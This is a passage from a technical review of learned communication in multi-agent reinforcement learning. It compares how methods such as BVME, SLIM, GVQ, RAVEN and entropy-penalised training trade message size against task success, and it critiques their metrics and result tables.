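| DICG | 5% | 86% | 80% |
| DICG with BVME | 5% | 86% | 82% |

Duan and colleagues summarise the first four rows as comparable or better performance with 67% to 83% fewer numbers per message. The win rate rises as the vector shrinks, although an ideal team with ten numbers should do at least as well as one with five, because it could ignore the extra five. Either the smaller vectors were easier to train with, or five runs are too few to rank the three sizes.

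The comparison also changes both the training method and the vector size. When Duan and colleagues compared BVME with GACG at equal sizes, they found the largest gains in the area under the learning curve at the smallest sizes. On 3s5z, the gain was 6.0 at a size of 2% and 3.5 at 5%, and it stayed positive at every size. On 8m_vs_9m, BVME gained at the smallest sizes, fell 1.6 behind at 12.5% and 15%, and moved ahead again with larger vectors. Since the penalty helped even with large vectors, some of the improvement in the table must come from better training and would probably remain if the vector stayed large.

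On the dense network, BVME made little difference. Plain DICG at 5% did about as well as GACG at 30%, so a designer could choose between more links and longer messages. A team of eight has 56 sender-receiver pairs. If DICG used all of them at 5%, GACG at 30% would send fewer numbers in total only if it used fewer than about nine pairs.

Another experiment tested whether the noise matters by comparing two versions of BVME. During training, one fed the noisy vector to the decision network, while the other calculated the same penalty but fed in only the mean. The noisy version reached a win rate of 88% on 3s5z, compared with about 82%, and 80% on 8m_vs_9m, compared with 72%. Duan and colleagues say that without noise on the decision path, the network can shrink σ towards zero to reduce the penalty and hide detail in the means. The formula doesn't support the claim that shrinking σ this far reduces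 the penalty, since its logarithm grows as σ approaches zero. But a decision network that receives the means without noise can use fine detail carried in tiny means, so the penalty wouldn't restrict the messages much. Duan and colleagues don't report a test with noise but no penalty, which would have shown whether the noise alone helps training.

Results also depend on tuning. Across nine combinations of penalty weight and prior spread, win rates ranged from 86.8% to 92.7% on 3s5z and from 78.3% to 88.2% on 8m_vs_9m. The best combination differed between the maps. On 8m_vs_9m, the worst and best combinations both used a prior spread of 0.02, but the worst had a weak penalty and the best a strong one.

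BVME's saving of 67% to 83% certainly applies to what each agent's decision network reads, but it is less clear whether it applies to what agents send. The agents pool their internal states through two layers of the network before the penalised vector is produced, and each agent then feeds that vector to its own decision network. Those layers are 128 numbers wide, according to the appendix. If agents ran them by exchanging states, the second exchange would carry 128 numbers per link, more than the 82 in a whole observation on one of the test maps. Duan and colleagues say that agents transmit the compressed vector, but that would require a different order of steps from the one in their equations.

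### When the message is also the agent's state

Canesse and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the shrinking of the agent's own internal state. In CommNet and IC3Net, an agent's message is its internal state, so a designer who cuts the message from 128 numbers to 4 also leaves the agent only 4 numbers for choosing its own action. Its decisions get worse even if its teammates needed only 4 numbers from it.

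Their system, SLIM, separates the two uses:

```
h = encode(observation)           stays with the agent
m = compress(h)                   d numbers, sent to everyone
c = attend(messages)              what the agent makes of them
a = policy(h, c)                  action
```

Even if a designer reduces *d* to one, the agent can still use all of *h* for its own decision. Messages arrive before the agents act, so an agent needs only one round to respond to what its teammates currently observe.

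SLIM can also keep a cache of every message sent since the start of the episode. An attention network reads the cached messages, each labelled with its sender and the time it was sent. This helps when old information is still true. In Predator-Prey the prey doesn't move, so a report that one corner is empty stays useful after the sender has moved on. In Traffic Junction the cars' current positions describe the whole situation, and Canesse and colleagues switch the cache off.

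With eight numbers per message, the cache shortened the average search in Predator-Prey from 5.22 to 5.01 steps on the easy level and from 14.3 to 13.1 on the medium level. It also improved the reward from −0.059 to −0.039 in SHAPES, where agents search an image for a coloured shape and see only a small patch. The cache stopped helping in Predator-Prey when messages were very small. Canesse and colleagues suspect that such short messages can't separate positions, times and senders.

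### One budget for different designs

To compare systems that save in different ways, Canesse and colleagues combine three quantities into a budget β:

```
share of the team that receives × rounds per step × numbers per message ≤ β
```

In SLIM, each agent sends a message to everyone once per step, so at β = 8 a message can contain eight numbers (1 × 1 × 8 = 8). CommFormer, a transformer-based system, uses two rounds of messages per step. In its sparse version, each agent sends to half the team, so a message can also contain eight numbers (0.5 × 2 × 8 = 8). In its dense version, each agent sends to everyone in both rounds, which leaves four numbers per message (1 × 2 × 4 = 8). Canesse and colleagues leave out the dense version at β = 1 because each message would have to be half a number.

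This conversion suits a network in which every link needs its own transmission. On a radio channel where one broadcast reaches everybody, sending to half the team saves nothing. The sparse CommFormer agent would then transmit 16 numbers per step, twice as many as the SLIM agent with the same β.

### Results across budgets

SLIM matched or beat the other methods at the largest budget, 64. The figures are averages over four training runs, and higher is better in every task except Predator-Prey, where fewer steps are better.

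| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy (steps) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium (steps) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

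In Navigation, agents that can't see one another must reach separate goals without colliding. CommFormer never learned this task. With 20 agents, SLIM scored 0.95 and TarMAC scored 0.02. SHAPES served only to test the cache.

Some of the competing methods may have been poorly trained. In Canesse and colleagues' runs, CommNet succeeded only 31.2% of the time on the easy crossing. That is about as often as cars that didn't communicate in Singh and colleagues' experiments, and far less often than CommNet did there. CommNet therefore seems to have gained almost nothing from communication on this level in Canesse and colleagues' runs, even with 64 numbers per message.

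They then trained every system again at budgets of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. SLIM stayed close to its best performance throughout, with a small drop in Traffic Junction at the tightest budgets. In Predator-Prey it needed 5.01 and 13.1 steps at β = 8, 1% and 4% more than at β = 64. CommFormer was competitive at large budgets but did much worse at small ones, and its sparse version was worse and less consistent. CommNet and IC3Net either did worse throughout or collapsed quickly as the budget shrank. TarMAC was similar, except in Navigation, where it held up better.

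SLIM's explanation doesn't easily account for TarMAC's results, because TarMAC already keeps messages separate from the policy's internal state. If sharing one vector were the whole problem, TarMAC should also have performed well with short messages. Canesse and colleagues point to its delay, since TarMAC's messages affect a teammate's action only at the next step. But SLIM also has a different attention network and, in Predator-Prey, a cache. The cache is the only part they removed to measure its effect. They didn't test a version of SLIM whose policy has to work from the narrow vector, which is the comparison most needed to test their explanation.

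Keeping the agent's own state intact also doesn't guarantee that its messages are useful. Sun and colleagues ran SLIM with only four possible symbols per message and a delay of one step, on a task where each agent in a ring knows only the next agent's goal. Removing all incoming messages from the trained teams lowered SLIM's return by 1.17 with three agents and 0.49 with four. It lowered the return of RAVEN, their own system, by 6.44 and 4.64. These conditions are harsher than those SLIM was built for, and Sun and colleagues didn't tune it for the task. Still, SLIM may look robust to smaller messages partly because it makes little use of them. Canesse and colleagues' budget comparison can't rule this out because it didn't test SLIM without messages, although cars that don't communicate do so badly in Traffic Junction that SLIM's messages must help there.

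### Do the two explanations conflict?

BVME and SLIM both compress what comes from teammates and leave the agent's own observation uncompressed. In BVME, the decision network receives the agent's full observation and the compressed vector. In SLIM, the policy receives the agent's full state and a summary of its teammates' compressed messages. BVME needs the compressed vector to feed the decision, and SLIM needs the agent's observation to bypass the compression. These requirements are compatible because they concern different information.

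GACG, which BVME builds on, also passes each agent's full observation to its decision network. It still lost performance with narrow vectors, so access to the full observation doesn't remove the whole loss. SLIM uses an ordinary narrow layer with no noise or penalty and loses little on the tasks it was tested on, so an information penalty isn't always necessary. The loss may have two causes. Narrow vectors can leave out something teammates need, and in some designs they also make the sender worse at its own job.

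An experiment could separate these causes by training four versions of one system on a task that teams can't solve without communicating, such as Traffic Junction with blind cars. The policy would receive either the agent's full state or only the narrow vector, and the messages would be either plain or noisy and penalised. Each version would be trained at every message size from 64 numbers down to one, with a silent team for comparison. If shrinking plain messages reduced performance only a little once the policy had the full state, Canesse and colleagues' explanation would be enough for that task. If performance still fell a lot, and adding noise and the penalty recovered most of the loss, compression would be a problem in its own right, as Duan and colleagues believe. A further version with noise but no penalty would show whether BVME's benefit comes from the noise or the penalty.

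### Fewer numbers or fewer bits

Both studies measure message size by counting numbers, but a number can take up many bits or very few. At SLIM's smallest budget, β = 1, a message is a single number, usually stored in 32 bits. Identifying any of the 196 cells in a 14×14 grid takes less than 8 bits, so the number could in principle do that with 24 bits left over. The budget therefore has room for the information the cars need, though it is tight for a neural network that has to learn to pack and unpack the number. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that β does not account for how finely a system rounds its numbers.

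IMAC's designers had addressed this in 2019. A sender has to round each number to some fixed step before transmitting it, and a good code then needs about as many bits as the entropy of the rounded message. A noiseless channel with bandwidth *B* in hertz and *K* signal levels can carry 2*B* log₂ *K* bits per second. If a team sends *n* messages per second, then:

```
n · (entropy of one rounded message) ≤ 2B · log2(K)
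```

A long vector with predictable contents may satisfy this limit when a short vector with varied contents doesn't. Suppose a number follows a Gaussian distribution and the sender rounds it to the nearest sixteenth. The number then takes about 7.7 bits to send if its variance is 10 and 6.0 bits if its variance is 1.

IMAC uses the KL penalty to keep messages close to a prior with a chosen variance. On a task where agents spread out over landmarks, a prior variance of 1 gave a better learning curve than smaller or larger values. The penalty weight also worked best at an intermediate value. Wang and colleagues conclude that too much compression loses information, while too little leaves redundant detail that slows learning.

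They also restricted trained teams by shrinking the variance of their messages during use. In a predator-prey game against IMAC's own prey, unrestricted IMAC predators scored 44.64, while predators trained with a variance of 5 or 10 and then held to 1 scored about 10. Chance clearly affects these scores, since the unrestricted pairing scored only 32.32 in another of their comparisons, but the drop is too large to dismiss. It probably occurred mostly because the receivers had never trained on messages shrunk this way, and had little to do with the one or two bits per number that the restriction saves. A designer who knows the communication budget in advance should therefore train with it.

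Karten and colleagues object that methods like IMAC sacrifice performance to save bandwidth, so agents omit necessary messages and still send unnecessary ones. But IMAC's best results came with some compression, so a moderate penalty on communication can also move a poorly trained team closer to the best achievable tradeoff between performance and bandwidth.

### Sending an entry from a codebook

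Vector quantisation gives each message a fixed size in bits. The sender and receiver share a codebook, a list of vectors learned during training. The sender produces a vector, finds the nearest one in the codebook, and transmits only that entry's position in the list. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, the codebook has 16 vectors of 64 numbers each, so a position takes 4 bits, compared with 2,048 for the vector itself.

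The system, GVQ, also has an information bottleneck and a gate. Four agents search a grid for targets, some of which several agents have to reach in sequence:

| System | Bits per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 13.8% |
| Random gate with a codebook | 1,400 | 22.1% |
| Information bottleneck, continuous messages | 2,616 | 28.8% |
| Complete observations | 2,800 | 35.2% |
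| GVQ, smaller codebook | 600 | 36.2% |
| GVQ, 16 entries | 800 | 38.8% |
| GVQ, larger codebook | 1,201 | 39.1% |

The information bottleneck alone did worse than sending complete observations, so it can't fully explain GVQ's lead. The random gate used more bits than GVQ and succeeded far less often, which suggests that much of the lead comes from choosing when to send. GVQ's results show a trade-off at low budgets. With stricter gates, success was 32.1% at 450 bits and 18.9% at 200. Above 800 bits, using 50% more bits raised success by only 0.3 percentage points.

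Removing both of GVQ's penalties on communication raised its traffic to 2,891 bits and lowered success to 35.2%, so the penalties seem to have helped. IMAC and BVME also need this comparison of the same system with and without the restriction. However, the GVQ result comes from a single simulated task, and the gain is only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

The saving of 71% over complete observations is harder to trust. Each agent sees a 5×5 area, so a complete observation takes at least 25 bits, even at one bit per cell. GVQ's 800 bits amount to 200 messages of 4 bits. A team that sends complete observations at every step sends at least as many messages, so it should use at least 5,000 bits, not 2,800. Either the comparison team compressed its observations, or the bit counts follow different rules. If the comparison team sent everything uncompressed, the true saving is larger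 than 71%.

GVQ's 4-bit messages could be smaller still. The agents use some codebook entries more than others, so the entropy of their choices is only 3.1 bits. Assigning shorter bit strings to common entries could cut traffic by up to another fifth with the same codebook. The information penalty doesn't directly reduce this entropy, because it applies to the continuous vector before the system picks an entry. By the paper's estimate, the chosen entry keeps 88% of the information in that vector.

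### What two bits can do

RAVEN goes further and sends one of four symbols, or 2 bits. In its main version, a teacher network with access to every agent's information estimates how good each of the receiver's actions would be. RAVEN sorts the sender's observations into 12 types and the receiver's situations into 12 conditions. It then tries all 611,501 ways of dividing the types into four groups, one for each symbol, and keeps the division that best preserves the estimated differences in value between the receiver's actions within each condition.

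The same news can require opposite actions under different conditions. Suppose news A means "go left" to a receiver on one side of a wall and "go right" to a receiver on the other, while news B means the reverse. Averaged over both positions, neither favours an action, so a method that relies on such averages would have no basis for giving A and B different symbols. But a receiver that has observed its own position needs to tell them apart. When Sun and colleagues had RAVEN average over conditions, it lost 83% of the benefit of communicating. An agent's own observation is therefore useful for interpreting short messages as well as for choosing actions, which is another reason to keep it out of the bottleneck.

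In one test, two agents each know only the other's goal, and messages arrive one step late. Returns closer to zero are better:

| System | Bits per message | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, same teacher | 0 | −19.3 |
| RAVEN with two symbols | 1 | −14.8 |
| RAVEN with four symbols | 2 | −9.5 |
| Four symbols learned in the usual way, same teacher | 2 | −14.5 |
| SLIM with four symbols | 2 | −18.8 |
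| NDQ | 96 | −21.3 |
| ExpoComm | 2,048 | −15.0 |

ExpoComm, which sends 64 numbers in each message, used about a thousand times as many bits as RAVEN and did worse. Sun and colleagues ran the rival systems with their default settings, and the teacher gives RAVEN an advantage that most of its rivals lack. The fourth row removes that advantage by giving ordinary training the same teacher and the same four symbols, and ordinary training got only about half the benefit. So the main difficulty at 2 bits was finding a good code. But RAVEN gained more than five points when its messages went from one bit to two, so a smaller alphabet did reduce performance.

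The goals in this task don't change during an episode. When RAVEN's agents sent a symbol only at the first step and remembered it, the return fell by just 0.06. Two bits from each agent per episode were therefore almost enough, and a system that sends 2,048 bits at every step is mostly resending the same information. Ratios like "a thousand times fewer bits" partly reflect how little communication the task requires.

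Longer messages may still be worthwhile on harder tasks. On MMM2, a difficult StarCraft map with ten units, a version of RAVEN that learns without a teacher won 87.4% of battles, compared with 57.8% for QMIX without messages. A version of ExpoComm with 4,096-bit messages won 94.5%. The 7.1-point gap between RAVEN and ExpoComm is smaller than the standard deviation across RAVEN's runs (8.3 points), and the two systems differ in many ways besides message size. Training RAVEN on that map with a larger alphabet would test whether the extra bits help.

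## Adding message entropy to the training loss

A codebook or a four-symbol alphabet fixes the size of a message in advance. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) instead adds a term to the training loss that should make the contents of messages more compact, without changing their length or number. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025) concluded that success and efficiency "can be optimized simultaneously rather than traded against each other". Zhang and colleagues made the same argument in June 2026 with a simpler version of the method.

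Success rates rose in most of the papers' experiments, by 20 percentage points for one system. But the teams sent about as many messages as before, and the quantity the papers call entropy doesn't measure how many bits a sender needs.

### The index and the loss term

A message in these experiments is a vector, usually of 128 numbers. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value of each number, divide it by the total, and treat the results as if they were probabilities:

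```
p_k   = |m_k| / (|m_1| + |m_2| + …)
H     = − Σ p_k · log2(p_k)      averaged over agents and rounds
index = H / success rate
```

They call this ratio the Information Entropy Efficiency Index, and a lower value is supposed to mean more efficient communication. For 128 numbers, H is 7 bits if they all have the same absolute value and 0 if only one is nonzero.

The loss uses a slightly different formula, because dividing by a success rate near zero would make the term enormous. With *S* for the current success rate, it is:

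```
loss = ordinary loss + w · H · (1 − 0.5·S)
w    = 0.01 · ordinary loss / [H · (1 − 0.5·S)],
       kept between 0.00001 and 0.005
```

The success rate is a count of finished episodes, so backpropagation can't improve it through this term. The term only pushes the network towards lower H.

When the changing weight *w* is between its upper and lower limits, the push on H is 0.01 × ordinary loss / H at any success rate, because the factor (1 − 0.5·*S*) appears in both the term and the denominator of *w* and cancels. When *w* is at either limit, the factor doesn't cancel, and the push gets weaker as success rises. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who say that *w* reduces the push while a team is doing badly and strengthens it as success improves.

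This assumes the program treats the weight as constant when computing gradients. If it doesn't, then between the limits the term is 1% of the ordinary loss and puts no pressure on entropy. The paper doesn't specify which.

Zhang and colleagues tested five systems on the easy level of Traffic Junction, which has up to five cars on a 7×7 grid, two one-way roads, and episodes of 20 steps. Cars see one cell in each direction. Each system was trained three times, for up to 2,000 epochs. The systems were CommNet, TarMAC, IC3Net, MAGIC and GA-Comm. The last two choose links in more elaborate ways. MAGIC uses a scheduler to decide who sends to whom, while GA-Comm switches links on or off and then weights the messages that arrive.

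### Before and after

With one round of messages per step, the results without and with the new term were:

| System | Success | Index | Approximate H, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.74 → 0.90 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 5.6 → 5.0 |
| MAGIC | 0.89 → 1.00 | 6.71 → 5.59 | 6.0 → 5.6 |
| GA-Comm | 0.94 → 0.94 | 5.21 → 5.21 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| IC3Net | 0.85 → 0.98 | 5.67 → 5.21 | 4.8 → 5.1 |
| TarMAC | 0.76 → 0.96 | 7.71 → 6.86 | 5.9 → 6.6 |

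Zhang and colleagues don't report the entropies, so the last column estimates them by multiplying each index by its success rate. The estimates are rough because both figures are averages over runs, and they can be too high if the runs differ widely. Suppose three runs all have an entropy of 5 bits and succeed 40%, 90% and 95% of the time. Their average success rate is 0.75 and their average index is 7.8, so the estimate is 5.8 bits instead of 5. CommNet's runs without the entropy term varied about that much, so the estimated fall in its entropy from 5.6 to 5.0 bits may not be real.

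Message entropy seems to have risen for IC3Net and TarMAC, but the index still improved because success rose faster. TarMAC's increase is unlikely to be an effect of averaging, since its three runs without the term had nearly identical success rates. TarMAC also had the largest gain in success, yet its final entropy of 6.6 bits is, by the paper's own measure, about the same as that of 128 numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution.

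### What the entropy measures

True message entropy depends on how often the sender produces each possible message. The H in these papers instead measures how evenly a single vector's magnitude is spread over its components.

The entropy score can differ completely from the information the messages carry. A sender that transmits (1, 1, 1, 1) at every step scores 2 bits, although its messages carry no information. If it instead transmits (5, 0, 0, 0) in one situation and (3, 0, 0, 0) in another, it scores 0, although the receiver can tell the two situations apart.

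In the four-target game, a sender could name the target with one of these sets of vectors:

| Target | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

Both codes carry 2 bits per message and lead to full success, but H is 0 for code A and 2 for code B. A receiver can turn one code into the other by multiplying by a fixed matrix, which the first layer of a neural network does anyway. A change of notation can therefore lower H without reducing the number of bits each message carries.

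The entropy term also differs from the information bottleneck, which penalises messages for varying with what the sender observes. With the entropy term, a sender can reduce the penalty to zero and still use a different message for every observation.

A concentrated vector could save bits if the sender transmitted only its largest components. A vector with 32 equal numbers and 96 zeros has an H of 5 bits, so a team at that level might be able to drop most of each message. But Zhang and colleagues send all 128 numbers at 32 bits each, so every message still takes 4,096 bits.

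### Ratios with success in them

During ordinary training, the index fell from between 20 and 23 to roughly 5 to 8 in all five systems. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents gradually learn to encode information more efficiently. They added the loss term because they reasoned that lowering the index directly would speed this up.

Most of the fall probably comes from teams getting better at the task. An untrained network sends nearly random vectors, which score about 6.6 bits. If an untrained team succeeds 30% of the time, its index is 6.6 / 0.3 = 22. If success rose to 100% while its messages stayed just as spread out, the index would fall by about two-thirds, to 6.6.

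H is also an average over rounds, so a second round of messages adds nothing to it. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that all five systems had a lower index with two rounds than with one, so they counted as more efficient even though they sent about twice as many messages.

The same paper's Topology Efficiency Index does count messages, since it is the success rate divided by the number of messages. The index rose for every system when Zhang and colleagues changed the loss, and they present this as a gain in efficiency alongside the gain in success. Dividing each success rate by its index gives the number of messages per epoch, which changed by less than 3% for four of the five systems and fell by about 10% for CommNet. Nearly all of the improvement in the index therefore comes from the higher success rates, which the paper already reports separately.

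Success per message can also be high for very poor teams. In the Predator-Prey experiments with a communication penalty, CommNet succeeded 79% of the time with 711 messages per agent and 37% of the time with 6. The second team scores more than 50 times higher on success per message, yet it fails in most episodes. A team that sends nothing and occasionally succeeds would have an infinite score. A designer needs to see the success rate and the number of messages separately to judge whether sending fewer messages was worthwhile.

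The third measure in the November paper, the Specialization Efficiency Index, divides the average cosine similarity between pairs of agents' messages by the success rate. Zhang and colleagues interpret low values as agents taking on distinct roles. But all agents in their framework share one network for encoding observations, so two cars may send different messages only because they see different things. Low similarity also isn't always desirable, because two messages that point in opposite directions cancel out in CommNet's average.

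In November, Zhang and colleagues trained with both the entropy and similarity terms, and CommNet reached a success rate of 0.99. In June, its best success rate with the entropy term alone was 0.92. The similarity term may have helped, but CommNet's results vary too much between runs to tell from this comparison. TarMAC did slightly worse with both terms (0.95) than with the entropy term alone (0.98). Neither paper tests the similarity term by itself.

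### One round against two

The stronger evidence in the June paper is a comparison with teams that exchange messages twice before each action. The brackets show thousands of messages per epoch at the end of training:

| System | One round | One round with the term | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.904 (832) | 1.000 (771) | 1.000 (1,537) |
| TarMAC | 0.789 (958) | 0.983 (965) | 0.995 (1,920) |
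| IC3Net | 0.874 (682) | 0.998 (699) | 1.000 (1,383) |
| CommNet | 0.748 (821) | 0.916 (765) | 0.999 (1,478) |
| GA-Comm | 0.975 (774) | 0.962 (772) | 0.961 (1,537) |

The entropy term hardly changes the number of messages sent (first two columns). TarMAC and IC3Net sent slightly more messages with it. MAGIC and CommNet sent about 7% fewer, but that is within the spread between runs. Even these small changes may have little to do with what the agents chose to send. If all five cars were always on the road, they would exchange 2 million messages per epoch in each round, so the counts evidently leave out cars that aren't on the grid. A team that brakes more keeps more cars on the grid, which would by itself increase the number of messages.

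Zhang and colleagues therefore show better learning at equal traffic, which can still be very useful to a designer. MAGIC, TarMAC and IC3Net came close to their two-round results with half the messages, so changing the loss helped them nearly as much as adding a second round. How close depends on how much failures matter, since TarMAC failed in 1.7% of episodes with the entropy term and 0.5% with two rounds. CommNet clearly still benefited from the second round, which cut its failures from 8% to 0.1%.

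GA-Comm's success fell slightly with the term, although Zhang and colleagues write that the term improves maximum success for every system. The fall is smaller than the spread between the runs without the term. The success rates also come from each run's best epoch, not its last. An epoch has 5,000 episodes, so choosing the best of up to 2,000 epochs could add most of a percentage point by chance. That hardly affects a gain of 20 points, but it makes a difference of one point uninterpretable. A team that learned the task and then got worse could still have a high best-epoch figure. Because the message counts come from the end of training, the success and the traffic in a cell may belong to different epochs.

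IC3Net with two rounds of communication succeeded 88% of the time in the November paper and almost always in the June paper. One round with the entropy term beats two rounds without it by 12 percentage points in the November paper, but the two do equally well in the June paper. Neither paper includes a two-round team trained with the entropy term, so they don't show whether the term and the second round fix the same problem.

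### Removing links instead of rounds

An earlier paper from the same group did reduce the number of messages by a learned choice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, arranged agents in a learned order in which messages flow only downstream. Agents early in the order share what they see and what they intend to do, and later agents take this into account before acting. Five agents on a 10×10 grid played Predator-Prey and a variant, Predator-Capture-Prey, in which agents have different roles. Fewer steps are better, and the brackets show messages per episode:

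| System | Predator-Prey | Predator-Capture-Prey |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 13.5 (331) | 38.8 (1,257) |
| HetNet, designed for mixed teams | 14.3 (249) | 25.9 (435) |
| IC3Net | 25.6 (343) | 52.6 (842) |
| Learned order | 16.3 (98) | 20.4 (138) |

When agents had different roles, the learned order beat the other systems on both task performance and communication efficiency. Part of the saving in communication comes from shorter episodes, but the team also sent about 60% fewer messages per step than HetNet. Shuffling the order while keeping the same number of links made this team much slower, so it mattered who informed whom.

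With identical predators, shuffling made little difference, and the learned order used 70% fewer messages than MAGIC but took 21% more steps. Zhang and colleagues call the learned order superior overall to every system they compared it with. That would be true of success per message, but a designer who needs the prey caught quickly would choose MAGIC. The table doesn't show whether the learned order could match MAGIC's speed if it used more links.

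### How well one round should do

Other groups have done much better on the easy level of Traffic Junction with one round and no entropy term:

| Study | Cars' view | No messages | CommNet | TarMAC | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | own cell | 30.2% | 93.0% | – | 93.0% |
| Das and colleagues | 3×3 | 84.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, without the term | 3×3 | – | 74.8% | 78.9% | 87.4% |
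| Zhang and colleagues, with the term | 3×3 | – | 91.6% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) also reports 100% on this level for a team that communicates, so the frontier at one round of full traffic must be close to 100%. The one-round teams that Zhang and colleagues started from were far below that, so success could improve without more communication.

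Their CommNet and TarMAC teams even did worse than the silent cars in Das and colleagues' experiments, which had the same view, grid size and arrival rate. Either the training went badly or the games differ, perhaps in their rewards. The June paper's appendix lists a penalty of 1 point per collision and no time penalty, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the usual 10-point collision penalty and a time penalty in October 2025. Without a time penalty, cars lose no points by braking, so success is weaker evidence that messages are useful. None of the three papers includes a silent team, so it isn't clear how much any of these systems gained from communicating.

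Das and colleagues also found that TarMAC succeeded 99.9% of the time with either one round or two, so a well-trained team doesn't need a second round on this level. The second round in the June experiments probably made up for poor training, and the entropy term did the same with less communication. The same result would be far more impressive on the hard level, where TarMAC does need its second round.

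### Why the term might help

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Penalising spread-out messages leaves fewer codes for the agents to search through, and concentrated messages give clearer gradients because the corrections go to a few components instead of all of them. Both reasons are reasonable, and both predict that the systems with the largest gains should end up with more concentrated messages. TarMAC and IC3Net apparently ended up with less concentrated messages. Their messages might have been more concentrated at some point early in training, but readers can't check because the papers don't plot H separately from success.

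The evidence on speed is mixed as well. IC3Net converged after 868 epochs with the entropy term and 1,345 without it, while CommNet took about 100 epochs longer with it. TarMAC converged slightly sooner with the entropy term, but in November, with both terms, it took 1,300 epochs instead of 480. These figures are hard to interpret because a team that gets stuck at 79% counts as having converged early.

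Some of the gains may come from a few failed runs among those trained without the entropy term. Without it, IC3Net averaged 87.4% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, about what two runs at 97% and one at 68% would give. If so, the term may have prevented an occasional failure, or the three runs with it may have been luckier. TarMAC's runs without the term, however, all stopped near 79%, while its runs with the term averaged 98% with little spread. That looks like a real effect of the changed loss, although lower entropy can't easily explain it.

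Zhang and colleagues also varied the 0.01 in the weight (α) and the 0.5 in front of the success rate (β) on IC3Net. Every combination they tested did better than training without the term, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The worst combination was α = 0.02 and β = 0.7, which they attribute to penalising necessary communication too heavily. But β doesn't affect how strongly the term pushes entropy down when the weight is between its limits, and at the limits a larger β weakens that push, so raising β can't have made the penalty too heavy. Either something else in the training depends on β, or the differences between settings are partly noise.

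### A fairer test

The most useful additional experiment would reverse the sign of the entropy penalty. If raising entropy helped TarMAC as much as lowering it, the benefit would come from some helpful disturbance to training, not from compact messages. An experimenter could fill the other gaps by testing a two-round team with the entropy term, a silent team, and one-round teams trained as well as those of Das and colleagues. To show that compact messages save bits, the experimenter could send only the largest components of each message, count the bits for their values and positions, and measure success again.

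Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on the same level with blind cars in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*. Their messages consist of binary symbols, so the size in bits is known. They trained each system five times and tested it on 2,048 separate episodes. Cars that sent no messages succeeded 30.3% of the time, and cars that sent 128 bits per message succeeded 97.0% of the time. Those messages are 1/32 the size of the 4,096-bit vectors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

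They then limited the channel to 512 slots per step. Each message lands at a random position, and messages that overlap are lost:

| Message size | Success | Messages lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 64.7% | 1.54 |
| 32 bits | 87.4% | 0.48 |
| Learned choice of 0, 32 or 128 | 82.8% | 0.64 |
| Random choice of 0, 32 or 128 | 63.2% | 0.63 |

Here, sending less clearly raised success, and the last column shows why. The random choice is a good control for the learned one because the two lost almost the same number of messages. The learned choice did about 20 points better than the random one, but it was unstable, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, and on average it did worse than fixing every message at 32 bits.

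## Vehicles and robots that share sensor data

In collaborative perception, vehicles, drones and roadside units exchange sensor data to detect objects that some of them can't see. For example, a camera on a traffic light can help a car detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry. Researchers in this field measure communication in bytes and often publish accuracy at many message sizes, so the shape of the trade-off is easier to see than in most reinforcement-learning studies. Training is also easier because the datasets list the true position of every object, which lets a network learn directly from its errors rather than through trial and reward.

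### Seeing alone and sharing everything

A network first turns each agent's camera or lidar (laser scanner) data into a feature map, a top-down grid of the ground with a vector of learned numbers in each cell. The agents send each other all or part of these maps. A receiver uses the sender's position and heading to line up the incoming map with its own, merges the two, and passes the result to a final network that draws a box around each object.

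Complete maps are far too large for vehicle radios. In an example from *V2X-DSC* (2026), a 256×256 grid with 64 numbers per cell takes about 16 MB. Sending ten such maps a second requires more than 1,000 megabits per second, but vehicle radios carry roughly 10 to 100.

The usual accuracy measure is average precision, or AP, which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 for AP50 and 0.7 for AP70. A correctly sized box for a 4.5-metre car can sit up to 1.5 metres too far forward and still count as correct under AP50, but only up to 0.8 metres under AP70. AP50 therefore mostly measures whether the system finds objects, while AP70 also measures how well it places them.

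Each system has two reference scores, one for an agent that receives nothing and one for an agent that receives complete maps. The difference between them measures how much the system gains from unrestricted communication.

### Sending only the confident cells

Most of a feature map describes empty ground. In *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), each agent runs the detector on its own map to give every cell a confidence score for containing an object. It then sends the vectors of as many of the highest-scoring cells as the communication budget allows. If there is more than one round, agents also exchange request maps showing where their own confidence is low, and their partners favour those cells when choosing what to send.

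The results below are for DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings in which a car and a roadside unit observe the same scene. Hu and colleagues give data volumes as logarithms, converted here to bytes:

| Data sent | AP50 | AP70 | Share of the AP50 gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 43.6 | 0% |
| 2.7 KB | 51.0 | 39.1 | 7% |
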